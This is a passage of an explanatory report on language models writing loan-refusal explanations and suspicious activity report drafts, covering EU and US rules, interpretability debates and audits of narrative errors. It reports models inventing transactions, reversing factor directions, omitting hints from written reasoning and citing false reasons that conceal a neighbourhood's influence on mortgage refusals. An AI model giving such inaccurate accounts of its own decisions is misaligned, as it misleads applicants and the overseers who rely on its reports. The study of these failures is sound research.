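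In October 2022 the country's highest court for business regulation, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, largely sided with bunq on this point. Dutch law required banks to establish the purpose of the relationship but did not prescribe a method, and DNB had not shown that bunq's method was inadequate. DNB won on some other points, including checks on politically exposed customers, such as senior officials.

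The ruling, sometimes described as a victory for AI, was about the freedom to choose a method. It did not exempt bunq from investigating what its systems found. In 2025 DNB fined the bank €2.6 million for not looking closely enough at signs of possible money laundering in 2021 and 2022. Better detection has limited value if alerts are poorly investigated, and a fluent narrative could make a poor investigation harder to spot.

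From July 2027, EU Regulation 2024/1624 will replace much of the national law in this area. Article 76(5) permits decisions by automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

- The system may process only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
- Meaningful human intervention must ensure that certain decisions are accurate and appropriate. They include accepting or refusing a customer, ending the relationship, and making the checks on a customer stricter or looser.
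- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The list of decisions that need human intervention does not mention closing an alert, so a bank might argue that it can fully automate that step. But closing an alert can also mean deciding not to report, and the regulation makes the bank responsible for assessing suspicious transactions. It would be safer to have a person review at least the uncertain cases.

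### What a bank may tell the customer

US banks may tell customers more than many banks had assumed. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the banking agencies also signed, confirms that a bank may discuss the transactions behind a report with the customer, including their dates, amounts and parties. This applies even if a knowledgeable customer might guess from the discussion that the bank has filed a report.

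The bank could ask the woman where her cash came from, or tell her that it is closing her account because of suspicious activity, but it could not tell her that it has reported her. If the deposits were the real reason for refusing her loan, the bank could write an honest notice that names them without mentioning any report.

A bank that uses a language model to write customer letters can reduce the risk of revealing that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) by keeping the report, the investigator's notes about filing and any field marked "SAR filed" out of the prompt. This is a stronger safeguard than instructing the model not to mention them. The prompt can safely include the relevant transactions.

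The EU's ban on "tipping off" goes further. Under Article 73 of the new regulation, a bank may not disclose that it is assessing a customer's transactions for suspicion, or that it may carry out a money-laundering analysis. A sentence that FinCEN considers acceptable, such as one linking an account closure to suspicious activity, could therefore be illegal in the EU. A language model trained mostly on American examples might produce such sentences for European banks.

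The ban also limits the right to an explanation in Article 76. If a European bank closes an account because of a suspicion, it may be unable to tell the customer the main reason. A language model could easily give a plausible commercial reason instead, such as low account activity. That would keep the suspicion secret but leave the customer with a false explanation to challenge. A bank would do better to use fixed wording that gives only the reasons it may lawfully disclose.

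### Language models that draft reports

Banks have a clear motive to automate this work. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes, depending on its complexity. But few published studies test language models on real cases, and theirs is among the few that describe both the models' errors and the opinions of working investigators.

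The researchers first gave raw case data to GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple, highly structured cases but became unreliable when a case involved several people, overlapping crimes and long transaction histories. They invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add information. Correcting the drafts used up the time they had saved.

Naik and colleagues don't report how many cases they tried or how often each error occurred. They cite other research in which language models often invented content in more than 20–30% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure errors in suspicious activity reports. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are several generations old. Newer models may well invent less, though a bank would have to test that on its own cases.

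The researchers then built Co-Investigator AI, which divides the work among several components:

1. Software turns transactions, account details and alerts into structured summaries.
2. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive data before they go to outside language models.
3. Statistical models estimate which crimes the activity resembles, and specialised components look for signs such as unusual locations or rapid payments.
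4. A language model writes a draft from these findings.
5. A checking component compares the draft's amounts, dates and identities with the original data and flags mismatches.
6. An investigator edits the draft.

This design suits the task better than a single prompt because the fifth step checks the draft against the records it is supposed to describe. A program can verify $37,500 exactly. The invented remark to the teller would be harder to check unless every statement of that kind had to cite a particular note in the file.

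Six investigators at a global fintech company rated the system's drafts. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. The researchers divided these scores by 5 and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved around 61% of investigators' time. But a rating of 3.06 doesn't mean that a 100-minute task took 39 minutes. It is close to the middle of the scale, and if the lowest possible rating counts as zero, it becomes

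(3.06 − 1) / (5 − 1) ≈ 0.52

Even 52% would reflect the investigators' opinion, not measured time savings. The "perfect accuracy" that the paper reports for detecting unusual locations also reflects opinion, since it comes from an average rating of 5. The researchers don't state how many drafts the investigators rated or how many contained a false statement, and they didn't time investigators with and without the system. The results justify a proper trial, but a bank couldn't use them to show that generated reports are accurate.

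The system also has an automated test that compares its drafts with reports written by investigators. The test checks details such as dates and amounts in the introduction, but for the body it uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how similar the meaning is. That comparison could miss small but serious errors. For example, it might rate "She sent the money to her brother" and "her brother sent her the money" as similar, even though the money moves in opposite directions.

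### Whether a draft can meet the filing standard

Neither FinCEN's 2025 answers nor its proposed rule prohibits using a language model to draft a narrative. Whether a bank must file depends on what it knows or has reason to suspect, and the narrative must report the facts accurately and completely. A model's draft can meet that requirement if the investigation was sound and someone has checked the text against the records.

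Checking a drafted report is in one respect easier than checking an explanation of a credit decision. Researchers still disagree about which attribution method gives the right reasons for a refusal, but an investigator can look in the ledger for a deposit of $9,400 on 3 March. Omissions are harder to catch. Comparing each sentence with the ledger won't reveal that the draft left out the customer's explanation about her father's tools, so the investigator needs to list the facts that matter before reading the draft.

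The duty to file a suspicious activity report belongs to the bank, which can't pass it to a vendor or a language model. FinCEN's proposed rule would also require each bank to designate a compliance officer in the United States who is responsible for the programme and its daily operation. Staff abroad could still do some of the work, but existing rules generally stop banks from sharing suspicious activity reports with them. A bank that wanted an overseas team to check generated drafts would need to resolve that restriction first.

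FinCEN has promised not to penalise responsible experiments, but the bank is still accountable for what it files. If it filed a report containing the invented remark to the teller, an examiner would object that the report was false, whether a person or a language model had written it.

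## Four views on whether a generated narrative can serve as the explanation

None of these rules forbids a bank from using a language model to write its explanations, but the text has to match the facts, whether those are a model's behaviour, the reasons for a refusal or a customer's transactions. Researchers disagree about when a generated narrative can do that. Some would replace the opaque model with an interpretable one. Others accept a narrative that rewords reasons computed by another method. A third group expects language models to explain their own decisions, and a fourth thinks supervisors should rely less on explanations and more on tests.

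### Use an interpretable model

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can understand without a separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she doesn't think anyone should trust a model on that basis. She wrote this in 2018, before language models could draft refusal letters, but her argument also applies to the narratives they write. Turning an attribution table into prose can introduce new errors and doesn't correct any already in the table.

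She also thinks people build better models when they can interpret them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

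1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, which she suggests might include credit scoring, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, object to post-hoc explanations for a different reason. A bank that has refused a loan, unlike a developer debugging their own model, doesn't want the most informative explanation, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the group with which the method compares the applicant. Even two models that make nearly the same predictions can yield different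 explanations. The bank can therefore "choose, among many different plausible explanations, one that suits their incentives". Nobody can prove that it chose wrongly, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision.

In the invented car-loan case, the bank's choice of comparison group decides whether debt payments or card balances rank first, and a language model would write either letter equally well. The bank has this choice even though its model is a logistic regression, which is interpretable. Interpretability only lets an examiner recompute both rankings and ask why the bank preferred one. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

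### How much accuracy interpretable credit models lose

Critics of Rudin usually object that interpretable models predict less well, so lenders using them would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Researchers often measure how well a model predicts with AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

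*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) still uses a 2015 comparison of 41 methods as its baseline. In that comparison, ensembles, which combine many simpler models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05). With a four-point gain, a lender would correctly rank about four more of every 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) also found that ensembles such as XGBoost consistently beat logistic regression and single decision trees.

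Rudin replies that such tests often compare modern opaque methods with old interpretable ones. Newer interpretable methods do better. One of them, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate effect for each input, so its explanation of a single case is exact. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) compared an interpretable method with two kinds of ensemble on 1,000 German credit records. All three classified between 75.5% and 76.5% of test cases correctly, a difference that means little on a dataset that small.

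The best measurements on large loan datasets come from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), which tested a milder restriction. It allowed selected inputs to push the predicted risk in only one direction, so that more debt, for example, could never lower it. Across five public datasets, the restriction lowered AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large ones. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 2.9% loss is about 0.023 and a 0.2% loss is 0.0016. The restriction rules out absurd results, but the models still combine many trees and so are not readable. Rudin places it at the lightly constrained end of her spectrum.

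How much accuracy the lender loses therefore depends on which interpretable model it adopts. Going back to a short logistic regression could lower AUC by several points. A modern additive model would probably lower it much less and might not lower it at all, although the direct evidence from large loan portfolios is thin. Recovering some of that accuracy may make the model less readable, because rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out. Hybrid models are a compromise that adds a more complex component to an interpretable core.

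A higher AUC may also matter less in practice than it seems. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built an ensemble with a higher AUC than any single model they tried. At the threshold they chose, it caught only six more of 1,422 defaulters than a well-tuned random forest and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. Both models are opaque, so the result doesn't show how an interpretable model would compare, but it does suggest that a lender should have to show the benefit of extra complexity in loans and losses. Rudin's weaker rule would be an easy first step, since it would produce the missing comparison for each lender's own portfolio.

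### Reword reasons that another method has computed

Geng and colleagues accept that lenders use opaque models, but argue that language models should serve as "narrative interfaces rather than substitutes for formal attribution methods". They reached this conclusion after finding that language models were much better at preserving a ranking they were given than at inferring one.

This arrangement lets the bank check the language model's work without understanding the language model, and the bank answers for the attribution method as it does for any other calculation. Geng and colleagues say that the attribution may inform the review of a refusal, but they don't treat it as legally sufficient and say that the lender still needs governance, validation and compliance controls.

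Banks publish little about how they use language models for this purpose. The paper's lead author works at Citigroup, so the idea has at least some support inside a large bank. Co-Investigator AI, the system for drafting suspicious activity reports, applies the same principle to transaction records.

Pratama and Tseng tested whether careful instructions can keep such a narrative accurate. Their prompt gave only the most important factors and the direction of each, and they turned off the randomness in the language model's choice of words. In a case they audited, the narrative still reversed three of the four main factors, describing them as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. The language model was tiny by current standards, at 2.7 billion parameters. A frontier model would probably make this mistake far less often, but the system had no check that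 would have stopped the letter from going out.

Supporters of rewording can reply that this system left out the check, an essential part of their proposal. Pratama and Tseng agree that the right design checks the text after the language model writes it. A program that looked up the direction of each named factor would have caught all three errors.

That reply addresses errors in the wording but not in the table. For Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME mostly identified the same inputs as important but ranked them differently, so a letter could match one method's ranking exactly and contradict the other's. Anyone who accepts checked rewording therefore still has to answer Rudin's objection to the attribution method.

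### Let a capable language model explain decisions itself

People usually find out why someone made a decision by asking them, and *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same with language models. A model may have information about how it made a decision that nobody could recover from its behaviour alone. Researchers call this privileged access.

A language model may explain a choice by guessing a sensible reason, so Plunkett and colleagues designed a test in which guessing wouldn't help. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as loans, flats or holidays according to random preferences, such as low ceilings over high ones. The training examples showed the choices but not how much each feature counted towards them. When asked later, the models reported these weights with moderate accuracy. Training them to report accurately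 improved the results, including for preferences the researchers hadn't instilled.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by researchers at Oxford, Berkeley, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, makes the strongest recent case. Explanations from each of the 18 models studied helped observers, also language models, predict that model's behaviour on similar cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers infer "an advantage from self-knowledge that external explanation methods cannot replicate".

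Other defenders hope training can make models' explanations more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) concedes that an ordinary model's explanation may bear no relation to the computation behind its decision, and explores whether training can fix this. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations tracked changes in their behaviour, even though the explanations used in training stayed the same. If that holds for commercial models, it would help banks whose vendors often update their models. In lending, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a mortgage approval system that produces the explanation as part of making the decision, instead of relying only on scores computed afterward.

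However, most of this evidence concerns averages, and each refused applicant has a right to her own reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer into a wrong prediction. The rate was about 7% for frontier models. If it were the same for credit decisions, a bank that sent 10,000 refusals might mislead roughly 700 people about how it would treat a similar application. This is only a rough guide, since none of the study's tasks was a lending decision.

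Critics also doubt that the models are introspecting. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because language models may produce text that pleases the reader. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models estimated the randomness setting used for their own output no better than the one used for other models' output.

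A language model might instead explain a loan officer's decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that predicting a person's choice, supplying a rationale for it and identifying its cause are different achievements, each needing its own evidence. A model could predict nearly all of an officer's refusals and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

The defenders claim less than these objections might suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents self-explanations as a complement to other methods and accepts that good average results may not be enough where safety is critical. Plunkett and colleagues note that people explain their own decisions accurately only some of the time. Their point is fair, because Regulation B lets a loan officer state the reasons for a refusal without any test of whether the officer has identified them accurately.

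Validators can already use self-explanations as hypotheses to test, but these explanations are not yet reliable enough to send to applicants unchecked. Two studies of language models on financial data, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), compare the models' stated reasons with SHAP values computed for the same models. A bank that made this comparison for every refusal would already have a list of computed reasons and could base its letters on that list.

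### Test the model's behaviour and hold people responsible

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess argue that "requiring a model to be fully explainable or interpretable can be misguided". They analyse a regulator whose aims differ somewhat from a lender's and who sees only a simple summary of the lender's credit model. The regulator can either ban any model too complex to understand completely, or allow complex models and reject those whose summaries reveal a problem. They prove that the ban can be better only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the difference between that model and the one the lender would choose. This usually means that the regulator and lender have very different aims, or that simple models predict almost as well as complex ones.

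They also argue that a summary should focus on the harm that worries the regulator, whereas general-purpose methods describe the model's average behaviour. They tested this on US credit bureau data with a model that used more than 500 inputs. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Restricting it to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. A general-purpose summary of the complex model allowed the regulator to cut the gap to 0.9 points, and a summary aimed at the disparity cut it almost to zero.

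Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can check whether a bank's explanations are genuine only if she can run the model on cases of her choosing. But then she can test the model directly for discrimination and ignore the explanations. Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that society should insist on interpretable models if it won't trust lenders with any discretion. If it will trust them with some, they consider outside testing a better safeguard than post-hoc explanation.

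Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly share this view, since the explainability waiver they propose depends on testing, limits on use and human oversight. Under this approach, a narrative can inform a customer but is not evidence that the model is sound.

The weakness of relying on tests is that the woman doesn't learn why the bank refused her. Bordt and colleagues would answer that a bank's explanation is unlikely to reveal discrimination anyway, whereas a test on thousands of applicants can. That answer is convincing for discrimination but not for mistakes in one person's file. If the bank wrongly recorded a payment as missed, a list of reasons would help her notice the error, and an audit of average behaviour almost certainly wouldn't.

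The law also limits how far regulators can go in this direction. Good test results don't excuse a lender from giving reasons under Regulation B or the GDPR. The CFPB's July 2026 amendment to Regulation B now gives a U.S. examiner who finds a 4.5-point gap less basis for acting on it.

### Where the views part

These researchers wrote mostly about credit or about language models in general, so the last column of this table extends their reasoning to crime reporting.

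| View | Model validation | Customer notice | Crime reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an interpretable model | Validators read the model itself. A narrative can't make up for an opaque one. | The reasons come from the model's own structure, and a language model may at most word them. | Readable rules or models should raise the alerts. The view has little bearing on the account of the customer's conduct. |
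| Reword computed reasons and check the text | A narrative can summarise test results but can't replace them. | A narrative qualifies if it matches reasons from a validated method. | A narrative qualifies if its facts match the bank's records and an investigator makes the judgments. |
| Let the language model explain | Self-explanations give validators claims to test. | A narrative could qualify once tests show that the model reports its reasons reliably. | The model could say why it flagged a customer, but the facts would still need checking against the records. |
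| Test behaviour and hold people responsible | Tests, monitoring and limits on use are the main evidence. | The lender gives the reasons the law requires, but applicants' main protection is outside testing. | The bank tests for missed and false alerts, and a named person answers for each report. |

The disagreement comes down to three points:

1. *Whether narratives report what the model used.* Rudin doubts that any explanation separate from an opaque model can do so reliably. Geng and colleagues think a narrative can if the language model receives the reasons from a formal method, while the defenders of self-explanation think a language model can sometimes supply them from its own knowledge.
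2. *Which reasons count, and whether people can act on them.* Bordt and colleagues think that a complex model offers many defensible sets of reasons and that the lender will pick the one that suits it. US law doesn't settle the matter, because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, the official comments demand reasons that are faithful to the model but allow different ways of selecting them. An accurate reason may also be useless to an applicant who can't change it.
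3. *Whether checking can catch the errors.* Checked rewording depends on this completely, and so does any use of self-explanations in letters to customers. Those who prefer interpretable models or direct testing doubt that comparing a letter with a table is enough, because the table itself may be wrong.

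## Whether a narrative reports the factors the model used

A bank can ask a language model to reword reasons another method has computed, to infer reasons nobody has computed, or to explain a decision the language model made itself. Measured error rates on these tasks range from one in 3,000 to worse than random guessing, so each task should be assessed separately.

### Copying a ranking

Geng and colleagues tested rewording and inference on the same loans. They drew 500 LendingClub loans that their two credit models, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, had not been trained on. The sample had equal numbers of correctly predicted defaults, missed defaults, correctly passed loans and false alarms. For each loan, they ranked the 24 inputs by importance and told GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to return the ranking unchanged. They did this for both credit models, which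 gave 3,000 outputs.

Every output had the right inputs in the right order except one, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" where the list had "Years".

This task was much easier than writing a letter. The outputs were lists of names, so they couldn't contain a wrong direction, a misstated value or an invented rationale. The prompt also left out the borrower's details, so the language models had little basis for producing a different ranking. All three language models are old by now, and newer ones probably copy lists at least as well. But the result shows only that a language model can preserve a ranking when that is its only task.

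### Writing prose from a ranking

Language models make more mistakes when they turn the ranking into sentences. He and Martens found at least one error in 31 of 100 first drafts by DeepSeek-V3, including 3 of the 20 on credit data. The model's usual error rate is lower, because the researchers deliberately kept the worst of four runs to test ways of correcting errors.

Van den Bulck and colleagues give better figures, because they compared five language models on the same 100 applicants from the German loan records. A separate language model extracted the statements from each letter, and a program checked those statements against the table. The percentages of correct statements for these applicants were as follows.

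| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

One hundred letters with three factors each contain about 300 directions, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about six wrong. If each error was in a different letter, the same error rate across 10,000 refusals from a bank would leave about 600 with the direction of a factor reversed. The model made more errors in ranking the factors, but a US lender can avoid those by not ranking the reasons, which Regulation B doesn't require.

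Getting the direction of a factor's effect wrong is harder to excuse. Across the study's four datasets, 86% of these errors presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call them plausible falsehoods because they usually match what people expect. In the German records, having no current account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history each lowered the predicted risk. Those three values account for 43% of the direction errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time.

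He and Martens found the same thing in school records, where a lack of family support had counted in a student's favour but the language model described it as a disadvantage. Errors are therefore most likely when the credit model uses a factor in a surprising way. An applicant most needs an accurate letter in these cases, because she couldn't guess the reason herself.

Language models make another kind of error when the table lists only favourable factors. In a third of the student cases, all three main factors pointed towards passing, but the student's predicted risk was still above the threshold for remedial classes. Both Mistral models then described favourable factors as unfavourable. One narrative referred to past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. The same situation could arise with a cautious lender. If the average applicant has a 10% risk and the lender's limit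 is 5%, it will refuse an applicant with an 8% risk whose main factors are all better than average. The language model would then have to explain the refusal from a table with no unfavourable factors.

These errors can also affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed its effect in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important factor for 70% of men but only 37% of women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, which make few errors of this kind, showed no such gaps in accuracy.

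### An audit of one narrative

Pratama and Tseng built a credit pipeline and checked one of its narratives line by line. They trained its credit model on public records of 32,581 loan applications. The model combines four tree-based models and a neural network, and a second, smaller network merges their five predictions into one probability. They computed SHAP and LIME scores for the combined model, rescaled both to a common range and averaged them.

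Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, wrote the narratives. Its prompt contained the predicted probability, a risk band, the applicant's details and the four main factors with their signed effects. It also listed the inputs that mattered most across all applicants and those to which the credit model was most sensitive. Each narrative had to be two or three sentences long.

The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model gave a 94% probability of default. The main results of the audit were:

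| Factor | Computed effect on risk | Effect according to the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.118 | Raised risk (correct) |
| Venture as loan purpose | −0.072 | Raised risk (wrong) |
| Income | −0.057 | Raised risk (wrong) |
| Age | −0.009 | Raised risk (wrong) |

The narrative reversed three of the four factors it named. It also left out the loan amount, whose effect was nearly three times that of renting. A loan equal to a year's income is an obvious reason for concern, yet the text reads smoothly without it. Pratama and Tseng think that Phi-2 relied on general beliefs about lending, such as the idea that ventures are speculative.

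They propose three checks that a program could run on every narrative:

- *Membership:* every factor in the text must be in the list that the language model received.
- *Direction:* the text must agree with the list about whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
- *Coverage:* the text must mention the most important factor.

This narrative failed all three. The researchers report that age wasn't among the four listed factors, though the applicant's details given to Phi-2 included it. A program can run the checks without a human reader or a second language model if it can recognise the factors in the text, which is the harder part in practice. The checks would miss other inventions, such as the narrative's remark that the venture "sets this case apart", so Pratama and Tseng call them necessary but not sufficient.

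The audit covers a single worked example, so it can't show whether Phi-2 fails like this in 5% of letters or in 80%. The figures from Van den Bulck and colleagues are a better guide to how often it happens. They suggest the problem is severe in small models and much rarer, though still present, in a strong one from early 2026.

### Faults in the table itself

The three checks compare a letter only with the attribution table, so Pratama and Tseng also measured how reliable their table was.

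SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but not on their order. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, and the two methods put 20 pairs in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is therefore

τ = (20 − 8) / 28 ≈ 0.43

Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 14 pairs, and with so few inputs, agreement on 20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The pipeline averages the two methods, which produces a third ranking that neither supports.

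The prompt also gave the narrator only the top four factors, which on average accounted for 72% of the total size of an applicant's attributions. Even a letter that reported all four perfectly would omit, on average, more than a quarter of what moved the score.

The researchers were also concerned about income. Among the 100 applicants whose scores they explained, income moved the score in its more common direction only 53% of the time, which they compare to a coin flip. This is weaker evidence of instability than the comparison suggests, because SHAP measures each input against an average. Even in a perfectly stable model, income should help people who earn more than average and hurt those who earn less, which alone could produce a nearly even split. But the figure does show that readers can't tell from the word "income" alone which way it counted, so a program has to look up the direction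 for each applicant.

Other results point more clearly to instability. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average, and attributions varied widely within groups of similar applicants. Two applicants with nearly identical files could therefore get different reasons, even if each letter matched its own attribution table.

The loan grade caused a different problem. In a logistic regression on the same data, a previous default was one of the inputs that raised the predicted risk most, but in the combined model it ranked 16th of 17. Previous defaults still mattered. However, the data also included a grade from A to G that already reflected the applicant's credit history. The combined model used the grade for this information, so SHAP attributed its effect to the grade.

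Suppose a lender gave a woman grade E because she defaulted on a loan two years ago. The table would list "loan grade" as the reason, and a letter that followed the table would not mention the default. If a language model added the default from her file, the letter would describe the lender's decision better, but the membership check would reject it. To fix this, the lender would have to trace inputs like the grade back to the facts behind them before anyone writes a letter. Whether the lender should then name the grade or the default depends on what counts as a faithful reason, and Shanklin and colleagues show that there are competing definitions of this.

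### Inferring the reasons

Geng and colleagues then removed the ranking and asked the same three language models to infer the top four inputs from the borrower's details and the predicted probability. In some runs, the prompt also included the correct answers for two other borrowers as examples. The table gives the average share of the true top four that each language model found.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
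|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Someone who picked four of the 24 inputs at random would find each true factor with probability

4 / 24 ≈ 16.7%

Without examples, three of the six results are below that level, and the best is less than seven points above it. For the logistic regression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all four factors for 381 of the 500 borrowers, or 76%. Random picks would miss all four only

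C(20, 4) / C(24, 4) = 4,845 / 10,626 ≈ 46%

of the time. A result that far below chance means that the language model guessed consistently but wrongly. It had a definite idea of what matters in lending, and the credit model was using something else.

The test may be somewhat too harsh. The 24 inputs include near-duplicates, such as the loan grade and its sub-grade, or the borrower's lowest and highest credit scores, and naming the wrong one of a pair counts as a miss. The logistic regression's reference ranking measures contributions from zero instead of from the average, so an input can rank high even when the borrower's value is ordinary. A credit analyst would more naturally name what is unusual about her. But the method still performs poorly even allowing for these objections, because the results for XGBoost, which use SHAP's average as the baseline, are barely above chance.

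The two worked examples helped considerably, especially with the logistic regression. The best combination still found only about half of the true factors, and GPT-4-turbo named all four for 13 of 500 borrowers. In a letter with four reasons, about two would be wrong, so a lender that sent it would not meet its duty to disclose the factors it actually considered or scored.

A more capable language model wouldn't solve the problem, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a second bank considers the invented car-loan applicant. Its model is the same as the first bank's, except that the weight on card balances is +0.01 instead of +0.02 and the weight on debt payments is +0.07 instead of +0.04.

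| Factor | Share at first bank | Share at second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Debt payments | +0.60 | +1.05 |
| Missed payments | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Years in current job | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | +1.60 | +1.60 |

Both banks estimate her risk at 35%, so both would send the language model the same prompt. The main reason for the first bank's estimate is her card balances, and for the second bank's it is her debt payments. If the language model gives the same main reason to both banks, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

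Recent work outside lending supports the view that the missing information matters more than the language model's ability. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on explaining refusals under seven sets of written rules covering public housing, food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. With the rules in the prompt, between 74% and 97% of explanations named a reason that applied, depending on the language model.

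Arunkumar V also withheld the rules from some of the open models. When the strongest of these, Gemma 4 31B, had the rules, 97% of its explanations cited facts that could have reversed the refusal if changed. Without the rules, the figure fell to 58%, and for public housing it fell from 100% to 15%. A bank whose credit model is a short list of rules could therefore put the rules in the prompt and expect reasonable results. A bank using an XGBoost model made of hundreds of trees would do better to compute the reasons and supply those to the language model.

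### Explaining its own decision

When a language model makes a decision, it at least has access to whatever produced that decision, but an influential early test suggested that its account often doesn't draw on this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both now far behind the most capable models, mentioned the hint in their written reasoning about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

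Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in lending, in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one they wrote a second version that changed only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and, slightly, its relative income. Four small open models decided both versions of each application and chose their reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report.

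The neighbourhood changed many decisions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York, but only 34.0% when the same applications were presented as coming from mostly white areas. None of the nine codes covers the neighbourhood, so the model could have reported this influence only as "other". Among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the Hispanic-area versions and 25.4% of the white-area versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical in both.

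Some of the stated reasons could not have been true. The prompt contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6% of these refusals for mostly Black areas of Georgia and in 45.9% of those for the white-area versions.

A letter that cited collateral when the neighbourhood's racial make-up had tipped the decision would defeat the notice rule's purpose of discouraging discrimination.

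Instructions didn't reliably help. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, the average gap in its refusal rates fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But the model then began to give a false reason, citing credit history more often for minority areas in 10 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

These results may not apply to the models a bank would use now. All four models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues leave frontier models to future work. They also used a prompt format that most of the four weren't trained on. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would have with that information.

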